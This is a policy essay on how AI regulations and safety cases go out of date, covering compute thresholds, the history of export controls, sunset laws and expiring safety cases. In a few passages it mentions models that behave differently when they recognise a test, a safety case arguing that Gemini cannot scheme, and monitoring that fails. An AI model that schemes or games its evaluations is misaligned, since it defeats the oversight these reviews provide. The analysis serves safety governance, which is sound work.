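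A compute threshold also depends on which computation the law counts. A developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages, since both states add later training to the original run. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is harder to deal with. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended law leaves this out. Neither state's definition mentions the compute that trained the larger model. The EU goes somewhat further, because a recital to the AI Act counts the operations used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the data usually takes much less compute than training the model that produced it.

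None of the three thresholds counts the operations a model uses after release. A model that spends longer on a question, or works in a team with copies of itself, can do more than its training compute suggests.

A possible alternative to a compute threshold is a limit based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits of this kind, with each developer staying below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A better training method lowers the loss, so such a limit wouldn't go out of date in the way a compute threshold does. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage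 in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A legislator who replaced compute with loss would be assuming that this second stage adds little danger.

### When a desktop computer counted as a weapon

The United States has tried to regulate computing with numerical thresholds before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers, which could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the early 1990s the threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS, and by 1994 the government had raised it to 1,500.

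From January 1996, the limits depended on the buyer. The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to military users in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

| Announced or in effect | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
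| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in six years, and five of the increases came within 31 months. A November 1997 law delayed the first of those five. Congress passed it after reports of unlicensed sales to Russian and Chinese laboratories. The law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to buyers in these countries, even civilians, and the president had to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising that level. President Clinton announced an increase in July 1999, but it couldn't take effect until January 2000. In between, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old limit.

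GAO, the auditor that later criticised agencies over knowledge questions, reviewed these controls several times. In 1998 it found that the government had relaxed the limits in 1995 without properly analysing what countries of concern could do with faster machines. In December 2000 it called the whole system ineffective. Buyers could link many ordinary computers together to match the performance of a restricted one, so a limit on each machine no longer controlled much. GAO again found the justification inadequate when the limit was increased in 2002.

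In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which suited modern processors better. But the new limit also went out of date. It started at 0.75, and the department has had to raise it several times.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the export limits applied to a product that customers could often buy from another country, whereas AI thresholds apply to making a model. But GAO's 1998 complaint is relevant to California. SB 53 lists five things for the Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the definitions, including thresholds elsewhere, simplicity, and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. The list doesn't include what a model of a given size can do, although the department must also consider recent evidence in general.

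Like the 180-day wait, the EU's process can delay a new threshold by six months. If Parliament or the Council took all of that time to consider it, the compute needed for a given capability would meanwhile fall by a factor of about 2.4, on the central estimate.

### Rules that come to cover too much

The export limits became outdated as they began to cover harmless machines, and the same can happen to AI thresholds. Suppose a processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations then costs about $14 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $3.5 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Most of their models will be well behind the frontier, but all will start out in the EU's strictest category for general-purpose models.

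Cheaper computing is a reason to raise a threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Which matters more depends on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to cover the few leading developers, the threshold should probably go up. To cover every model that could help somebody make a weapon, it has to come down, and the law will then also apply to many harmless models. SB 53 mostly has the first purpose, since it calls for a definition that fits models "at the frontier", but its definition of catastrophic risk fits the second better.

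The original RAISE Act had another condition that could go out of date. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations counted only if the computing cost over $100 million. At the prices above, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so a fall in price of less than a third would have exempted an equally capable model just above the threshold. The amended law dropped this condition.

Lawmakers can describe what a system can do instead of counting operations. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law but would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would cover systems people already use.

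A serious objection to any list of traits is that a description that fitted only imaginary systems when it was written can fit an ordinary product two years later. For example, developers already use models to write code for training their successors, so a ban on AI that helps to improve AI would cover much current work unless it set a limit on how much help was allowed.

The sponsors can reasonably reply, however, that a precursor by definition comes before the danger, so a ban that caught no system until it was superintelligent would come too late. They also want to pause advanced AI development, and Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December. For someone who believes that, covering some existing systems is part of the purpose. The objection is strongest where a trait also describes software that nobody considers dangerous.

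In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. Kaplan also writes that developers must avoid it "without human oversight". That condition would permit a researcher to use Claude to write training code, but a court would then have to decide how closely the researcher has to read the code.

### Deciding one model at a time

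A government can also review each model before release instead of relying on a fixed definition. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which it had once applied to fast computers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

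This kind of review has an advantage over a compute threshold because officials can respond to what a model does, however few operations went into it, and legislators don't have to amend the statute when training methods improve. But it still assumes that reviewers are capable of recognising a dangerous model within 30 days. They may not be if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

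The main drawback is that developers can't tell in advance what the government will accept. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology should favour definitions that let a company know before training whether the law will apply. A company can work this out for a compute threshold with the formula above, but not for a decision that officials make after seeing the finished model. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

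Unpredictability is probably worst for small developers, since a large one can absorb a 19-day withdrawal and has staff who talk to the Commerce Department. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat similar models alike, or whether a company's relations with the administration affect the outcome. Published criteria would help with both problems. They would also go out of date, but outsiders could point out when they did.

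## Can an expiry date be written into a safety case or a law?

California's definition of a frontier model stays the same until the legislature changes it. Legislators could have used a sunset clause instead, which ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A developer could likewise put an end date on a safety case. Experience elsewhere suggests that expiry dates can prompt people to review a decision but rarely lead them to withdraw it.

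### Dates, triggers and monitors

There are three main ways to make an approval or a rule expire.

| Design | How it works | Who must act | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The approval or rule ends on a set day | Whoever wants to keep it | Renewal becomes routine |
| Trigger | The approval or rule ends when a measurement passes a set value | Whoever takes the measurement | People choose or adjust the measure so that it never passes |
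| Continuous monitoring | Software compares live data with a limit for each claim | Whoever receives the alarm | Nobody owns the alarm |

Choosing an expiry date means guessing how long the evidence will stay valid. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose an expiry date for every AI test result. Ratings by crowd workers might last weeks and a controlled study with people months, while a mathematical proof would never expire. Expired evidence would count as "uncertain, not disproved". But nobody has established the right periods. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) calls its own scheme "not a validated expiry schedule" and notes that age alone doesn't show how wrong a result has become. A new model may score about the same as the old one on an easy task but far better on a hard one.

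*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats evidence as if it lost a constant share of its strength over time:

E(t) = E₀ × exp(−λt)

where E₀ is the initial strength of the evidence, λ is the rate of decay and t is the time since the test. When the strength falls below a threshold, somebody has to certify the system again. With invented numbers, evidence that starts at 0.9 and decays at 0.05 a month reaches a threshold of 0.6 after about eight months. The paper warns, however, that real decay is often sudden. A new tool can make a test result irrelevant overnight, however recent the test was.

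A trigger can respond to such a change if somebody can measure it. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of its models. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. That change was reasonable, but it shows that a developer can easily move a deadline it set itself.

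Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now combines dates with triggers. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. Anthropic therefore decides whether the triggers have been met. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes a similar complaint about the company's promise to argue that its models are safe: "They decide what is a good argument."

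A developer can also get around an expiry date by rerunning an old test to make the evidence look fresh. Gilda and Gilda rightly reply that rerunning a weak test renews only weak evidence, but even a strong test can miss newer attacks.

Monitoring avoids the wait for a review, but somebody has to check both the alarms and the monitor itself. At Ocean Bank, software gave a fraudulent transfer a risk score of 790, but nobody was checking the scores. Gilda and Gilda's own testing software had a fault that recorded every failed script as a success. Their routine tests missed it, and they found it only by examining the database.

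The designs fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a possible unexpected risk.

### What happened when states put dates on agencies

Many American states have written expiry dates into law. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981 (Daniels 1994, *Termination, Innovation and the American States*). Under a typical law, an agency expires after four to twelve years unless the legislature votes to keep it, usually after legislative staff or state auditors have reviewed it (*Sunset Legislation in the States*, by Brian Baugus and Feler Bose).

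States had ended 271 agencies and boards by 1982 and about 325 by January 1989. The counts come from different surveys, but they suggest that the pace fell from about 45 a year to fewer than ten. Early reviews probably removed the bodies nobody wanted to defend. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* reports that states ended about 13% of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, most of them minor. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104 new ones.

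Texas still uses its sunset law. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7% of the number of reviews. It abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire but moved the lottery to another department. The reviews change agencies far more often than they end them, and 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law.

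Many of the sunset laws did not last either. Daniels reports that twelve states had repealed or suspended theirs by about 1990, and that all but one had legislatures with little capacity for thorough reviews. The Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, says that South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that reviews cost much more than they brought in.

Despite these results, expiry dates could still be useful for AI, because a safety case has no employees or voters to defend it, although the developer's sales may depend on it. But a government that requires renewals without hiring people to examine them should expect to approve nearly all of them.

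### Reviews that gather new evidence

A review is of little use if the reviewers see only the old evidence. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US programmes that combined a commitment to review a rule with an organised effort to collect new evidence. They examined 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found only five that did both. Six others were agencies' promises to review their rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these promises had been kept. The US road safety agency studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of none it had adjusted as a result.

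The most developed of the five programmes sets limits on air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review each limit every five years. The agency has often been late, and it started several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. The reviews still led to changes in the limit on airborne particles. It originally covered all sizes, but studies showed that smaller particles were more strongly associated with harm to health, so the agency changed it to cover those under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had also paid for extra research in time for the reviews.

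In air safety, accidents trigger reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, and authorities have implemented over 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. McCray and colleagues also note that the pressure for these arrangements came from outside the agencies. For AI, both findings are reasons not to let a developer measure its own model and then decide whether the result ends its permission to run the model.

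### Safety cases that change with the data

A dynamic safety case links each claim to data that arrive while the system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the idea to Denney and colleagues, who later used probability to update the claims. One simple version treats the evidence from before release as a number of trials and adds later results to it:

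estimated failure rate = (earlier failures + new failures) / (earlier trials + new trials)

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past its model's filters (the numbers here are invented). Its earlier evidence is equivalent to one failure in 2,000 trials. Testers then make 1,000 more attempts, and four get through. The estimate rises to five in 3,000, or one in 600, so the claim no longer holds. The developer must then reconsider every broader claim that depends on it.

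Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system for managing such updates in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* by linking claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that the developer sets in advance. After each update, the developer compares the new version with the old one and records who approved it. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations use a model that another company can change without notice. These organisations may not know that their safety case no longer describes the model they are using.

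Monitoring suits some claims better than others. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike those it was designed to handle. Those inputs all pass through the system, but an AI developer can't see what a user does in a laboratory after closing the chat window. The developer might find suspicious questions in its logs but can't tell from them whether the answers helped, so an inability claim also needs regular tests with people.

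There is little sign that any frontier developer or government has adopted the full method. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* noted that frontier companies had not yet published any safety cases. Google DeepMind later published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend.

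Six outside reviewers examined that safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They wanted it to include a justified period of validity and an explanation of what behaviour would invalidate its argument. These omissions matter because the argument assumes the model lacks certain skills, and the developer is working to improve some of them because they also make a model more useful. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve a decision. They argue that developers should start the safety case when they start development and maintain it until they retire the system.

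Existing AI rules come closer to a mix of dates and triggers. The EU has a code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must assess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to doubt it. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, describes lighter tests at set trigger points, monitoring after release, and a new risk assessment before a developer updates its report on a model.

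### What should happen if nobody acts

An expiry date suits a permission, because the activity stops when the permission lapses. If a restriction expires, the protection it gave disappears. A safety case supports a permission to run a model, so it should lapse if nobody renews it. A law that makes developers manage catastrophic risks is a restriction, so it should stay in force until somebody changes it. Some laws are permissions, however, such as a law that lets the police search phones, and the searches stop if it expires.

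The default matters because it is much easier to block a bill than to pass one. Under a sunset clause, opponents of a safety law can end it by delaying its renewal, even if they lack the majority to repeal it. Florida let its law on trucking companies expire in July 1980, and the legislature had to deal with safety regulation later in separate bills. Another state abandoned automatic expiry in 1992, so its legislature now has to pass a bill to end an agency, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

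But stopping by default could hurt customers who depend on a model, including people who use it to defend computer systems. Texas allows an abolished agency to continue for up to a year, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2021). A year would be far too long for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but the developer could restrict access to vetted users instead of shutting the model down.

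A strict default is also hard to maintain under competition. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its protections weren't ready. The current one promises a delay only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. The company argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. That may be so, but a developer's voluntary promise to stop is then weakest when stopping would hurt the developer most.

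Laws without an end date can keep outdated thresholds, as US export controls did when they came to cover a desktop computer. A legislature could put an expiry date on the threshold alone and keep the rest of the law. If the legislature didn't confirm a compute threshold by that date, a regulator would have to choose a new one, and the old one would apply until then.

A compute threshold is also a permission, because it exempts every model below it. If that exemption expired by default, the law would cover more models whenever legislators did nothing. This would be safer than a threshold that exempts increasingly dangerous models, but the law could then cover many small developers whose models are harmless.

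### The cost of frequent reviews

Reviews are hardest on small firms because much of the cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. If a review costs $300,000, again an invented figure, two a year would take 12% of the revenue of a firm that brings in $5 million a year, but less than 0.1% for a company with revenue in the billions.

Frequent changes also make planning difficult. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the government may soon soften or remove. They suggest that firms may even prefer a bad rule to one that keeps changing. Some officials told them that budgets for writing new rules were already tight and that agencies couldn't afford to re-examine old ones.

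One reply is that a review date announced years ahead is easier to plan for than a sudden intervention, such as the US order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Governments can also limit frequent reviews to the most capable models. Anthropic's policy suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, and that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. If a small firm's model is dangerous, a government could pay for the tests but shouldn't exempt the model, because the firm's size doesn't limit the harm.

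### An example from release to fallback

All names, dates and figures in this example are invented. A company plans to release a model on 1 March 2027 on the grounds that it doesn't significantly help novices make a dangerous virus. The model will run only on the company's own computers.

| Entry | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives novices no significant help |
| Assumption | Novices can't do the laboratory work, even with good written advice |
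| Evidence | A trial with harmless materials; novices with the model were at most 1.3 times as likely to succeed |
| Refuting test | A new trial with current tools; the claim fails if the upper estimate exceeds 1.5 |
| Owner | Dr Lund, head of biosecurity, who can restrict access without approval from the sales department |
| Review date | 1 September 2027 |
| Trigger | New tools raise the model's score on a fixed set of laboratory questions by ten points, or automated laboratories become easy for novices to use |
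| Fallback | Within seven days, filters block detailed virology answers for everyone except vetted researchers |

The limit of 1.5 is demanding. The real trial with 153 novices could not have shown that the limit was met, because its range of plausible results extended to 2.62.

On 10 June, outside testers report that a new tool has raised the model's score from 61 to 74. They haven't shown that the tool helps anyone in a laboratory, but the old trial no longer covers what users can do. Lund turns on the filters on 15 June and orders a new trial. On 1 September the new trial is still running, so she can't renew the claim and the filters stay on.

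In October the trial gives an upper estimate of 1.9. The company can no longer support its claim, although the result doesn't prove that the model helps novices, so it writes a new safety case that relies on the filters. If the estimate had been 1.3 again, Lund could have removed the filters and set another review date.

The arrangement works only if the filters are ready before the company needs them. NIST similarly requires agencies that use restricted authenticators to plan for a replacement. Outsiders should choose the trigger's questions as well as run the test.

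### How early to start, and weights that nobody can recall

Mosca's inequality, x + y > z, shows how early the company has to start building the filters. Here y is the time needed to build them, and z is the time until the model, with better tools, can significantly help a novice. The term x is how long people can keep using the unfiltered version after the filters are ready, for example because some business customers are slow to switch.

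Suppose y is six months, x is one month and z is ten months. The last unfiltered use then happens after seven months, which leaves three months to spare. If tools improve twice as fast, z falls to five months, and novices could get significant help from the unfiltered model for two months.

If the company publishes the model's weights, it can't recall the copies, so x has no end. The sum x + y is then larger than any finite z, even if the dangerous improvement is decades away. Theft of the weights would create the same problem.

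An expiry date could stop the company from distributing more copies, but it wouldn't affect those already downloaded. Before release, the company would therefore have to argue that no future tool will make the model dangerous, or that other defences, such as DNA screening, will be strong enough by the time one does. A regulator could still put an expiry date on the company's permission to publish later models, because nobody outside the company has those yet.
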